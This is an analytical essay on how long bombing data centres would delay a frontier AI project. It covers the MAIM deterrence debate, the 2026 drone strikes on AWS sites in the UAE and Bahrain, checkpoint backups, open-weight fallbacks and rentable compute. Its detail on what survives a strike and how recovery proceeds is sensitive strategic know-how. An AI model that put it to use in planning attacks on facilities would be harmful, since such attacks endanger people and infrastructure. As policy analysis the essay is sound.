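# How long military strikes on computing facilities would delay an AI project

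## What an AI project consists of, and what counts as a delay

A frontier AI project is an attempt by a company or state to build an AI system at least as capable as the best existing ones. Such projects depend on data centres, which are large buildings full of specialised chips and the power and cooling equipment to run them. Data centres are expensive and hard to hide, and some strategists think a state that feared a rival's project might bomb them. Iranian drones damaged Amazon's commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during a war in March 2026 (World Economic Forum, 2026).

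Bombs can wreck a data centre, but it is much less clear how long the loss would delay an AI project, because the project can carry on elsewhere with saved copies of its work, rented chips and the same staff. This recovery is usually called reconstitution. A project has reconstituted once it can again pursue its goal, whether in repaired buildings or by other means.

### What a bomb destroys directly

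An AI project produces a model, which is essentially a very long list of numbers called weights. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the length of the list at hundreds of billions to trillions of numbers. The weights are set through training, in which software shows the model huge quantities of text and other data, measures how far its output falls short, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve it. The software repeats this process for weeks or months. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations by the estimate that the paper uses, and larger models existed at the time.

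Chips fail during such a long run, so developers have the software save the state of the training at intervals, in copies called checkpoints. If the hardware breaks down, engineers can load the latest checkpoint onto other suitable chips and continue, losing only the work done since the last save. They can recover from a bombing in the same way, provided that a copy of the checkpoint is stored somewhere else.

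Running the finished model is called inference. Customers use the model to get answers, and developers use it for their own research, for instance to write code for the next model. The Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* notes that data centres are used for both training and inference. Frontier training uses thousands of chips at once, whereas one copy of a finished model runs on far fewer. This is why Scher and colleagues want governments to stop a dangerous model before anyone has trained it. Once the weights exist, controlling training is no longer enough, because anyone who has the weights needs only enough chips to run the model.

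Besides weights and training data, a project has code (the programs that prepare the data, run the training and test the result) and staff who know how to make all of it work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies together have about 5,000 researchers, and report a common belief that only hundreds are critical to frontier development. Brookings' *The National Security Implications of Building Frontier AI Data Centers Overseas* lists the physical parts needed for advanced training: masses of chips, large buildings to house them, a great deal of electricity, and elaborate cooling. The newest and largest sites have their own power plants or transmission lines, so damage there may extend to the power supply.

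A bomb on a data centre destroys chips, buildings, and power and cooling equipment. It also destroys any copies of the weights, data and code stored there, but copies elsewhere are as good as the originals. It kills or injures people on the site, but the researchers may not be among them, because they can direct the work from offices far away. The project therefore loses mostly its most expensive physical parts, and most of its intellectual work survives. How much this helps the project depends on how quickly it can find other chips.

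### Why anyone asks

Much of the present debate goes back to *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025), which proposed a doctrine named Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They worry about superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If only one state had it, that state might dominate every other state or lose control of the AI, and either outcome would threaten its rivals. The rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it got that far, and a state that foresaw this would hold back. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang deny that they are calling for attacks and say they are describing a deterrent that may soon exist between the major powers.

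The doctrine rests on the claim that an AI project is easier to sabotage than to protect. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that nothing can currently shield an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building one underground would take three to five times as long as usual and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Cooling it would be a serious engineering problem, expanding it later would be very difficult, and it would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal insiders. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a later defence of the idea, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) add that security at most AI companies is lax and that the supply chains for the best hardware are fragile.

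Even if nearly all of this is true, it doesn't establish how long a strike would delay a project. The argument compares the cost of breaking a data centre with the cost of protecting it. The delay depends instead on how hard the data centre is to replace or do without, and that might not be hard even where protection is hopeless. The paper's list of ways to sabotage a project also runs from espionage and tampering through cyberattacks to missiles, which it says would probably be unnecessary. The paper also observes that chips, being physical, can be controlled directly in a way that algorithms and data cannot. It makes this point in favour of export controls, but the point also implies that bombing could destroy a project's chips and leave its algorithms and data intact.

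How long a delay would have to be depends on its purpose. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a stalemate that postpones superintelligence, but they do not intend it to last for decades. Hendrycks and Khoja speak of "some years", until states can move to an arrangement they can verify. Delaney uses a shorter threshold in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review of the debate. He counts sabotage as successful if it delays the rival's AI development by at least six months, and in the best case the two sides then negotiate a slowdown.

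Some proposals for international agreements also provide for force, but its purpose there is to stop prohibited AI work. In 2023 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky called in *TIME* for a moratorium on frontier AI development whose members would be willing to bomb a violator's data centre. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, notes that such proposals assume that stopping a project in this way would forestall AI smarter than humans. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, also at MIRI, allows military action against AI hardware as a last resort. Except in emergencies, milder measures such as sanctions must come first. The action must end once the coalition has certified that the forbidden activity has ceased, or once the violator's chips are verifiably surrendered or destroyed.

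The halt under this treaty might last for decades, but a single strike would only have to stop the project until inspectors, chip tracking and export controls, which are meant to maintain the halt, could take over. Without those measures, an attacker who wanted to stop a project permanently would have to do so in one campaign or be willing to bomb again whenever the project revived. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses a quantitative model to examine whether permanent denial is possible. It concludes that strikes on computing power would delay a state determined to have superintelligence but would not prevent it from succeeding.

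A delay of eight months would thus count as a success for Delaney, but it would probably be too short for Hendrycks and Khoja, and useless to anyone who wanted permanent denial. Anyone estimating which of these results a strike would produce has to define what they are measuring first.

### Three clocks

In an invented example, a project has 100,000 identical chips, 80,000 at a large site and 20,000 at a small one. Its goal is a model that can carry out a month-long research task without help. Reaching this goal will take another 1.2 million chip-months, where a chip-month is the work one chip does in a month. With all its chips running, the project would reach the goal in twelve months.

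Then bombs destroy the large site. A recent checkpoint survives elsewhere, and the small site carries on. After four months the project has rented 50,000 chips from cloud companies. After nine months it installs 30,000 new ones in a building that was already nearly finished, which brings it back to 100,000. The large site itself needs thirty months of clearing, construction and waiting for electrical equipment. (The example assumes that chips at different places can share one training run without loss, which flatters the project.)

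Recovery can be measured from the day of the strike to three points. The destroyed site works again after thirty months, the project regains its former computing power after nine months, and it reaches the stated capability after 16.7 months. In the first four months, the 20,000 remaining chips do 80,000 chip-months of work. In the next five months, 70,000 chips do 350,000. That leaves 770,000 chip-months, which the restored total of 100,000 chips completes in another 7.7 months.

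The project's recovery time can correctly be given as 30 months, 9 months or 16.7 months. The 30 months matter to the building's owner or insurer, and an analyst who counts chips will arrive at 9. But an attacker who feared the capability cares about when it arrives, and even 16.7 months overstates that delay. Twelve of those months would have passed without the strike, so the strike made the project 4.7 months late.

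The project's delay can be much shorter than the time needed to rebuild a site. Suppose the project had finished training its model the week before the strike, and a copy of the weights survived. If the feared capability came from using that model, the 20,000 chips at the small site might be enough to run it at once. The delay would then be close to zero, even though the large site would be out of use for thirty months.

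### Delay as the difference between two dates

Delay, then, is the date on which a project reaches a milestone after a strike, minus the date on which it would have reached the same milestone without one. In symbols, for a milestone *M*,

*D(M) = T₁(M) − T₀(M)*,

where *T₁* is the date with the strike and *T₀* the date without it. The definition is simple, but the second date is awkward. Once the bombs have fallen, anyone can wait and see when the project reaches its milestone. Nobody will ever see when it would have done so otherwise, and so *T₀* is always an estimate, even for a strike that lies decades in the past.

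The estimate can also change the answer a great deal. The example assumed that the project would stay at 100,000 chips, but AI projects have grown in recent years. Suppose instead that another 100,000 chips were due at the large site after six months, and that the strike made the supplier sell them to someone else. Without the strike, the project would have done 600,000 chip-months of work in the first six months and the other 600,000 in the next three, finishing in nine months rather than twelve. With the strike, it still finishes after 16.7 months, so the delay is 7.7 months rather than 4.7. The clock for computing power doesn't capture this difference, because it still stops at nine months, when the project has regained its original 100,000 chips. Without the strike, the project would have had 200,000 chips by then and finished its work.

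An estimate can also overstate the delay from a strike by including delays that the project would have had anyway. Suppose that a power shortage would have idled 40,000 of the large site's chips for the first five months. Without the strike, the project would then have taken fourteen months, so the strike delayed it by only 2.7 months.

Both computing power and algorithms change along the two paths. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less calculation, and Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the number of operations needed falls by two-thirds each year. For this reason, *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* states its milestones in effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. If a new method halves the calculation a task requires, the same chips provide twice the effective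 compute. The author forecasts the growth of effective compute without a strike, makes a second forecast with a share of the chips removed, and measures how much later the second reaches the chosen level. This method applies the definition above and has the same difficulty with *T₀*, because the estimated delay can be no more accurate than the forecast of undisturbed growth.

The definition also covers only one project. If a competitor reaches the milestone first, a strike that delays its target by years may delay the arrival of the capability by much less. Scher and colleagues guess that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Bombing an American project might therefore give the attacker no more time than that, however long rebuilding took.

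An estimate of the delay can follow the order in which the invented project recovered. It starts with what survives: the weights, the code, the data, the chips that the strike missed and the people who know how to use them. It then covers what the project can borrow, mostly other people's chips, and what it can replace, which depends on how fast factories, builders and power companies can deliver. An analyst can turn the missing computing power into months only after these steps, by comparing when the project would reach a stated milestone with and without the strike. The last step is to judge whether the delay would last, since the attacker may strike again, and the state that owns the project may give it up or invest far more in it than before.

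## What happened to the data centres hit in the Gulf in 2026

The Iranian strikes on Amazon's data centres are the closest thing so far to a real test of how data centres recover from an attack. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the Amazon division that runs them, rents computing power and storage to other companies. It groups its data centres into regions and divides each region into availability zones. A zone is one or more data centres that AWS runs separately from the region's other zones, so that one failure does not stop them all. The regions in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain have three zones each.

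The data centres took far longer to recover than the companies that used them. Some AWS customers were running again within a day or two, but nearly eight months after the first strikes, AWS had still not brought either region back to normal.

### The strikes and the damage

The United States and Israel began their war on Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran responded the next day by firing on the Gulf states. AWS was slow to say what had happened. In its first message, quoted by 404 Media, it said that "objects" had struck a data centre in one of its Emirati zones and started a fire. The fire department had cut the power, including the generators, and AWS was waiting for permission to turn it back on. It expected to restore the zone's connections within several hours.

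A zone in Bahrain lost power the following morning. AWS did not confirm until that night that drones were responsible, in a message preserved in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), a log of the company's public updates. Drones had hit two Emirati facilities directly, and another had come down close to a facility in Bahrain. The strikes had damaged the structures and cut off power, and in some places the water used to fight the fires had done further damage. Two of the three Emirati zones were badly impaired. The third was working normally, apart from services that depended on the other two.

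AWS did not publish how many servers it had lost. Centrum.cz's *Íránské drony vyřadily datová centra Amazonu*, a Czech news article, relays figures that Business Insider took from an internal AWS document. In the worst-hit building, 14 racks of servers were out of action and the drones had affected five more. Water had got in and the cooling had failed. These figures are second-hand, and they don't quite match AWS's public statement, since the document apparently recorded one direct hit and one indirect hit in the Emirates. But if the figures are roughly right, the drones directly disabled few servers, and the loss of power and cooling did much of the harm. AWS's own messages are consistent with this. Before it could restart the damaged zone in Bahrain, it had to repair the building, the cooling and the power supply, coordinate with the local authorities, and make sure staff could work there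 safely.

On 24 March Amazon reported further disruption in Bahrain from drone activity, without saying whether a drone had hit the site or landed nearby (Reuters, summarised by BTW Media). Tom's Hardware reported that another strike in early April left several zones "hard down". Customers had problems before April, when most press accounts say the whole region was lost. On 26 March MongoDB, which runs databases for other businesses, reported in its public outage log, *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026), that it could no longer modify its customers' databases in Bahrain. By 1 April those databases had stopped working.

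### What AWS could and could not restore

AWS's estimates of the repair time kept growing. On 1 March it expected repairs to take several hours, on 2 March "at least a day", and early on 3 March it said only that recovery would be prolonged. Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (2026) reports that on 30 April AWS expected the work to take several months and stopped billing customers for the affected services. The first estimate was too short by a factor of hundreds. New strikes explain part of the error in Bahrain, but AWS had made its first forecast before anyone could inspect the damage. An attacker or defender estimating the delay in the first few days would have no better information than AWS had.

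On 15 September AWS announced that some customer data was permanently lost. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) sets out the two notices, one for each region. The status of each zone was as follows:

| Zone | Early March 2026 | AWS notices of 15 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UAE, zone 1 | Working, with some knock-on faults | Affected; recovery work continues |
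| UAE, zone 2 | Badly impaired | Data held only here is lost |
| UAE, zone 3 | Badly impaired | Affected; recovery work continues |
| Bahrain, all three zones | One zone without power, two working | Data held only in this region is lost |

Zone 1 in the Emirates survived the first strikes, but by September AWS listed it among the affected zones. The full notice for the Emirates, preserved in StatusGator's *Monitoring Dashboard*, gives no reason for the change. AWS said the damage in Bahrain spanned several zones and was more than its spare capacity arrangements could withstand.

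By then AWS had also stopped describing the job as a repair. It was "working on replacing the affected infrastructure" in the Emirates, it said, and would report on progress in the coming months. For Bahrain it promised only a further update in early 2027. These were still the latest announcements when EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reviewed the situation on 26 October. A Wall Street Journal article, reprinted by the Hindustan Times as *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, reports that more than six months after the strikes, over 130 AWS services were still disrupted in Abu Dhabi and 140 in Bahrain. AWS had restored five in each place.

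The case therefore gives only a minimum time for restoring a damaged site, and only for this war and this owner. Some records make the outage look shorter than it was, so anyone collecting recovery times from status pages needs to read the incident messages as well as the status labels. Pingoru's log marks the Bahrain incident as resolved on 21 April, after 50 days, although the region was offline at the time. MongoDB marked its own incident as resolved on 3 September, but said in the same message that the problem was continuing and that it only wanted to tidy its status page.

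### How quickly the users moved

AWS said in September that most customers had resumed work in other regions, either from backups or by copying data they could still reach. It gave no figure, and it has an interest in saying that customers recovered. But several customers published how long they took to resume work, and the times were short.

The most detailed record comes from Kong, a software company whose Konnect service helps businesses manage the connections between their programs. Kong's *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026) begins with error rates rising in the Emirates early in the afternoon of 1 March (GMT). Kong's engineers decided to move the service to the two healthy zones in Bahrain, but essential AWS services there were not responding. After about 28 hours they had a version running that let customers download their settings but not change them. After about 40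 hours they had moved everything, although analytics data was hours behind and a debugging tool did not fully work. Two days later they found and corrected some address records that still pointed to the failed region.

Other firms reported similar recovery times. Careem, a Dubai company that runs a ride-hailing and delivery app, moved to other AWS regions overnight, according to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage*. The delivery company Talabat, the trading app Sarwa and the financial firms Alaan and Hubpay were also working again within days, according to EnterpriseAM's *AWS signals its Mideast services aren't coming back online soon*. EnterpriseAM's own website was also affected. At that point AWS's main storage service was getting better at handling new data, but it could not reliably return data stored before the strikes. EnterpriseAM moved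 its site to another region and filled the gaps by hand from copies on its own computers. The software firm AutoRABIT took longer, listing an incident at its Emirati service from 2 to 14 March in *AWS ME-CENTRAL-1 Region Outage (UAE)* (2026).

Recovery times for banks are less certain. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank (ADCB) restored its mobile app and contact centre after about 48 hours, while its branches, cash machines and web banking kept working, according to ADCB (2026). The bank did not give a cause. The National (2026) reported that customers of First Abu Dhabi Bank, Emirates NBD and Emirates Islamic also had trouble with digital services, and that it was unclear whether ADCB's problems were related to the AWS fire. The 48 hours may therefore be the time ADCB took to recover from the strikes, or from an unrelated problem at the same time.

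Kong recovered in under two days by moving its service to Bahrain, but lost the new site a month later because both places were within range of the same enemy. Error rates in Bahrain rose on 23 March, and on 2 April the company declared an indefinite outage there and told customers to use its service in Europe, India, Australia or the United States instead.

Customers whose only copy of their data was in Bahrain fared worst. From 1 April, MongoDB told these customers that they could not recover their data, move their databases to another region or restore them from backups inside the region. One customer wrote in a post on Amazon's support forum, *AWS Bahrain (me-south-1) Outage*, that the storage volumes still appeared on the screen but every attempt to copy them failed. The hosting company Cloudways still had its Bahrain incident open after 107 days, according to Pingoru's *Cloudways incident*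 (2026).

Many of these customers had time to act. Late on 2 March, when two of the three zones in Bahrain still worked, AWS began advising customers there to back up their data outside the region. The second disruption came about three weeks later. Some customers may have trusted the remaining zones. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that AWS had designed the zones to cover for one another in a local failure, such as a fire or a power cut, and had left remote backups to customers. The loss of two Emirati zones at once defeated recovery plans that relied on a neighbouring zone. The law may have held other customers back, because the Emirates generally restrict domestic companies from sending data abroad. The Wall Street Journal reported that the government allowed some of them to do so while AWS worked on its facility.

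A second copy of the weights in the next building, or even elsewhere in the same country, might also give an AI project little protection. AWS's customers benefited from having a copy beyond the reach of the war and the right to use it there.

### A fire in peacetime

The war continued around the damaged sites, so the Gulf case does not show how much of the delay came from slow repair and how much from continued danger. An accident in South Korea offers a partial comparison, because nobody was attacking the country. On 26 September 2025, a battery fire at the national government's data centre in Daejeon took 709 online government systems out of service, by the interior ministry's corrected count. The government had every reason to hurry, since citizens needed these systems for post, identification and other everyday business. Even so, fewer than a third were running again two weeks later,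 and the last ones took months.

The fire also destroyed the government's G-Drive, an online store where civil servants kept their working documents. It held about 858 terabytes and had no outside backup because, officials said, it was too large. Some documents also existed in other systems or on employees' computers, but those with no other copy were lost, as in Bahrain.

Daejeon suggests that recovering from serious damage to a data centre can take months even without a war. But the Korean government restored most of its systems far sooner than AWS did in the Gulf. The war is probably one reason, but the damage and the owners' choices about what to restore and where also differed.

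### How far an AI project resembles these customers

The AWS sites were general cloud facilities. They ran apps, databases and websites for many customers, each of which needed only a small part of AWS's capacity elsewhere. The developer of a frontier model might have lost tens of thousands of specialised chips that it was using together, and it could not count on finding as many idle elsewhere. Such capacity is scarce even in ordinary times. In Haranas (2026), *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, Justin Copie, head of the AWS partner Innovative Solutions, remarked on the scarcity of computing power for AI. Careem's overnight move is good evidence of how fast a prepared company can move its software and data, but it is no evidence that a developer could replace a large training cluster in a night or even a month.

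An AI project might be better backed up than the cloud customers were. Each of those businesses had to decide for itself whether to pay for a remote backup, but a single developer can decide once for everything it owns. Its most valuable file, the weights, is also far smaller than the Korean document store, and so easier to back up.

The eight months show what one commercial owner achieved in a war zone, and it would be a mistake to use them as an estimate of how fast a determined state could rebuild. The sites that the drones hit were much smaller than a large AI data centre, which costs at least $50 billion per gigawatt of capacity, mostly because of its chips, by the estimate in the Wall Street Journal article. On size alone, one would expect a destroyed AI campus to take longer to replace. But Amazon had little reason to hurry back to Bahrain. The country might come under fire again,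 and most of the customers served from there had already left. Amazon had also committed $220 billion to capital spending in 2026, mainly for new infrastructure, and much of that was going to places that were not under attack. A government that regarded its AI project as vital might spend much more on speed, or it might start again somewhere safer.

### What the strikes did to building plans

Investors have not abandoned the Gulf, although some have hesitated. The largest project is a campus in Abu Dhabi meant to use 5 gigawatts. OpenAI had agreed to be its first tenant and planned eventually to take a fifth of the capacity. People familiar with the matter said OpenAI had still not signed a lease, according to the Wall Street Journal, which concluded that the deal appeared to have stalled. OpenAI did not respond to the newspaper's questions. The war may not be the only reason for the delay.

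Construction has continued. Iran's Revolutionary Guards singled out the first part of the campus, a 1-gigawatt project called Stargate UAE, in a threatening video in April, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Big Tech's Data Center Assumptions Are Unraveling* (2026). In October EnterpriseAM reported that the first 200 megawatts were still due by the end of the year. It found no general halt to work on more than $100 billion of AI projects in the region. Some were running late, partly because builders worldwide were competing for the same equipment and partly because of the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. Tahir Gok, a digital infrastructure consultant, said the boards of several international developers had become more cautious about new commitments.

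The strikes have also led officials to reconsider what to build. The Emirati government is considering a network of data centres across the country instead of a single 26-square-kilometre campus, according to a Reuters report relayed by EnterpriseAM. The plan is not final, and it would leave Stargate UAE where it is. Spreading out the chips would reduce the share that an enemy could destroy at any one site. Officials have also suggested building underground and placing drone defences near the sites, the Wall Street Journal reported. Underground construction is much slower, so a country that chose it would get its computing power later even if it were never attacked.

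Oracle, another large cloud company, has kept expanding in the region but prefers not to say where all its sites are. Cormac Watters, an Oracle executive, says in The National's *Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2026) that customers have begun to ask about a "digital embassy", which would let a country move its data and services abroad in an emergency and keep control of them. He says that this is already possible but complex, and that banks, for example, would need their regulators' approval. Such an agreement would have to be in place before an attack to save much time afterwards.

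Most of the protective measures that security analysts discussed with EnterpriseAM, such as nets, jamming equipment and missile defences, are meant to keep drones out. The analysts also suggested storing spare parts so that engineers could begin repairs without waiting for deliveries.

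## Checking whether weights, code and data survive

Some of Amazon's customers in Bahrain permanently lost data because they had no copy outside the region. An AI project could lose its work in the same way, and replacing its chips would not recover that work.

### What each kind of copy is good for

The weights are enough to run a finished model, but resuming an unfinished training run requires more information. The optimiser is the part of the training software that sets how far each weight moves at each step. The usual optimisers belong to a family called Adam and keep two running averages for every weight, one of the recent corrections and one of their squares. A full checkpoint contains the weights, these averages and some small records. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) lists these records for one training system, including the number of steps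 completed, the position reached in the training data and the state of the random-number generator.

A strike might leave only an unfinished model's weights intact. *DataStates-LLM* (2026) calls the optimiser's state essential for restarting training, and *LLMTailor* (2026) warns that training resumed without it can show large spikes or noisy updates. Losing that state would set the run back but probably not end it. People who adapt openly released models usually start from the weights alone, and the optimiser builds up new averages as training continues.

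If no checkpoint survives, the project has to start again from its training data and code. It also needs both to continue from a checkpoint, since a record of how far training had got through the data is useless without the data. A text collection of 20 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), at about four bytes each, would fill 80 terabytes, which is large but manageable. Images and video can take far more space.

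Code takes up very little space, and programmers commonly have copies on their own computers. The methods behind a model are harder to keep track of. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) explain in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that these methods are spread across source code, documents, messages, experimental systems and people's heads, so they can't be isolated in one file as the weights can. This makes them hard to protect from theft and presumably hard to destroy in a strike. But a project may also have no complete list of them. After a strike, it might discover that a program for cleaning the data existed only at the destroyed site, and staff would have to rewrite it from memory.

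### How large the copies are

Developers commonly store each weight in 2 bytes, so a model with a trillion weights takes up 2 terabytes. A full checkpoint of the same model takes up about 14 terabytes. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) counts 14 bytes per weight: 2 for the working copy used in calculation, 4 for a more precise copy, and 4 for each of the optimiser's two averages.

Working systems come close to this figure. The Olmo-core software doesn't save the working copy of the weights, because it can recreate that copy from the precise one, so its checkpoints should need 12 bytes per weight. One of them, for a model with 166.7 billion weights, occupied 1,863 gibibytes (2.0 terabytes), which matches. *BitSnap* (2025) gives 2.3 terabytes for GPT-3, an older OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, or about 13 bytes per weight. Some checkpoints are smaller. In *FlashNext-RL* (2026),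 a full checkpoint took 923 gigabytes and the 2-byte weights about 225, which works out to about 8 bytes per weight, probably because part of that model was frozen during training.

Models with a trillion weights are no longer exceptional. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, according to the investor Tunguz. The table shows how long it would take to send copies of such models over a line carrying 10 gigabits (1.25 gigabytes) a second.

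| Model | Weights (2 bytes each) | Time to send | Full checkpoint (14 bytes each) | Time to send |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion weights | 2 TB | 27 minutes | 14 TB | 3.1 hours |
| 2.8 trillion weights | 5.6 TB | 75 minutes | 39 TB | 8.7 hours |

These times assume that the line is otherwise idle and runs at full speed. A developer without such a line could put even the largest of these files on a few hard disks and send them by courier. Size is therefore not a good reason to have no backup, although it affects how recent the backup can be.

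### How much of a training run the project would lose

A bombed project loses the work it has done since the last checkpoint that had fully arrived somewhere safe. Suppose it saves a checkpoint at noon every day and sends it to another city, which takes three hours. If bombs destroy the site at two o'clock on Wednesday, Wednesday's copy is incomplete, so the project has to go back to Tuesday noon and loses 26 hours of work. If the bombs fall just after three, it loses only three hours. In general, if the project sends a copy every *I* hours and each takes *C* hours to arrive, it loses between *C* and *C + I* hours of work.

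If the invented project with 100,000 chips lost 26 hours of work, its delay of 4.7 months would grow by only about a day, since the project is back to its full number of chips by the time it finishes. But if it had sent nothing off site for two months, it would have to repeat another 200,000 chip-months of work, and the delay would rise to 6.7 months.

Published checkpoint intervals are much shorter than a day. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes the training of Upstage's Solar Open model on a cluster of 504 chips. Checkpoints were saved every 2.23 hours in the main phase of training, and every 3.32 and 1.36 hours in two later phases. Each crash lost 0.98 hours of work on average, and reloading took a median of 31 minutes. *Save early and often with multi-tier checkpointing* (2025), by the Google engineers Messer and Kakurin, reports that Google's cloud customers could once save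 only every 30 minutes, and presents a system that cuts the interval to under five minutes. Google Cloud advises that the best interval may range from a few minutes to several hours.

These intervals are poor estimates of how much training a bomb would erase, because developers choose them with broken chips in mind and keep many of the copies close to the chips. The Solar Open checkpoints all went to one storage system that served the whole cluster. *FlashNext-RL* kept its full checkpoints on the training machine's own disk, where a save took about 70 seconds, and accepted that replacing the machine would mean losing the checkpoint. In the system that Han and colleagues built, each machine keeps recent changes in its own memory and in that of a neighbour in the same rack, and sends complete checkpoints to remote storage less often. A power failure in the rack wipes out both copies in memory.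 The remote copy survives that, but it may be in the same building, since "remote" here only means away from the training machines.

There is also a reason why off-site copies might be rarer. *From Detection to Recovery* uses a standard formula for the best interval between checkpoints,

*T* = √(2*δM*),

where *δ* is the training time lost to each save and *M* is the average time between failures. Saving more often wastes time on saves, and saving less often wastes work in crashes; the formula finds the interval at which the total is smallest. Saves cost Solar Open about 18 seconds in the main phase and crashes came every 56 hours or so, which gives 45 minutes. Now suppose that sending a checkpoint off site costs a minute of training, and that the developer expects to lose a whole site once in ten years. The formula gives 54 hours. A developer that had not thought about war might reasonably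 send a copy every two days or so. If it expected an attack within about a month, the same calculation would give five hours.

The figures for an off-site copy are invented, and the formula leaves out the cost of storage, which can be high. Storage use on the Solar Open cluster grew by about 510 terabytes in 55 days, mostly because of checkpoints. Still, the calculation suggests that a surprise attack would destroy more work than one that followed weeks of open threats.

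### Why there may be many copies, or few

A finished model that customers use is very likely to survive, because companies with many customers usually run their models in several data centres, each of which needs a copy of the weights. More than one company may also hold the weights of an unreleased model. In October 2023 OpenAI said it shared the weights of such models only with Microsoft, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*.

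In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. The promise also covers models put to significant internal use from then on. It only rules out deletion, so a single well-kept copy would satisfy it, and a strike on the building holding that copy could destroy the weights.

This offers little protection to a model still in training. It has no customers, so nobody has distributed its weights around the world, and the copies used to serve older models do not include the optimiser's state. If the attacker fears what the next model will be able to do, the most important checkpoint has the fewest copies.

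The risk of theft pushes developers to keep even fewer copies, because a thief needs only one and each backup is another place to steal it from. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, recommends that developers gather all copies on a limited number of monitored systems with controlled access, and reduce the number of people who can reach them. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it required two people to authorise access to weights and began to limit how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold them. It aims to make the limit so low that a thief would probably be caught before the whole file was out.

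A limit on outgoing data would also slow any legitimate backup subject to it. At a hypothetical limit of 100 megabits a second, 2 terabytes of weights would take 44 hours to send. A 14-terabyte checkpoint would take 13 days, and would be that far out of date when it arrived. The developer could open a faster route for backups or send disks by courier, but it would then have to guard the route or the courier.

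A careful developer can avoid most of this conflict. A limited number of systems can still mean two or three, far apart. The developer can also encrypt the backup, which makes it useless to a thief who doesn't have the key. The key then has to survive too, so the developer needs to keep a copy of it away from the site whose loss the backup is meant to cover.

Developers of frontier models publish little about how many full checkpoints, if any, they keep away from the training site or how old those copies are, and they have good reason to be discreet. An outside analyst can reasonably assume that the weights of finished models survive. For a run in progress, the most likely loss seems to be hours or a few days of training, because an off-site copy costs so little compared with the chips, but the analyst should also estimate the delay if the whole run is lost.

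### If every copy is lost

Even if the strike, perhaps together with sabotage, destroys every copy of the project's weights and checkpoints, the project can still download somebody else's model. Several companies publish the weights of their models, and once thousands of people have downloaded them, no attacker can destroy every copy. If the project has chips to run these open-weight models, its capabilities need not fall below theirs.

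In May 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated how high that floor was, using a capability score that combines many tests. For each day from January to late May 2026, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the leading model of any kind was not significantly better. On average, that date was four months earlier. This method favoured the open models, because it counted one as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the statistical re-runs. When Epoch AI required the open model's best-estimate score to be higher, the gap grew to six months.

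Open models may be further behind than Epoch AI's main figure suggests. Epoch AI notes that they tend to do worse on tests whose questions are private, possibly because their developers tune them more heavily to public tests. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, finds that the gap is almost twice what public tests show. If that applied to Epoch AI's main figure, the lag would be nearly eight months. The lag also varies by skill. Epoch AI's list of findings, *Open-weight models*, puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026. A September test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly put it at about seven months.

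Some observers think such numbers understate how useful the open models are. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3, another open model, can do many of the coding and agentic tasks that earned Anthropic its revenue. (In agentic tasks, a model works through many steps by itself.) The newsletter Interconnects points out that standard tests run the models with very simple tools, rather than the coding programs they were trained to work in. Test scores may therefore be a poor guide to what a project could do with an open model.

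Epoch AI can only compare models that have enough public test results, and leading companies do not always release their best models. For a bombed project, this is probably the most important omission. If the project's own model was three months ahead of the best released model, and open models were six months behind that released model, switching to an open model would set the project back nine months. A project already six months behind the leaders might lose almost nothing.

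A project that falls back by nine months could be delayed by more or less than that. It would still have its staff and, with luck, its data and code, and it would know which methods had worked. It could repeat the lost training run without repeating the failed experiments that came before it, or it could try to improve the open model. A run that had taken two months on all the project's chips would take two months again if the project could replace them at once, but ten months with only a fifth of them. Better open models would probably come out during those ten months.

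## Counting the computing power that remains or can be rented

A bombed project that still has its checkpoint needs chips to load it onto. The quickest source is any chips it has at other sites, where it might restart within hours or days. It can also move chips from serving customers to research, which might take days or weeks. Renting from other companies in the same country probably takes weeks or months, although the government could speed this up by ordering those companies to make room. Renting from cloud companies abroad might be just as quick in peacetime, but after an attack their governments would also have to allow the rental. These times are guesses, because no developer is known to have replaced a large training site that an enemy destroyed.

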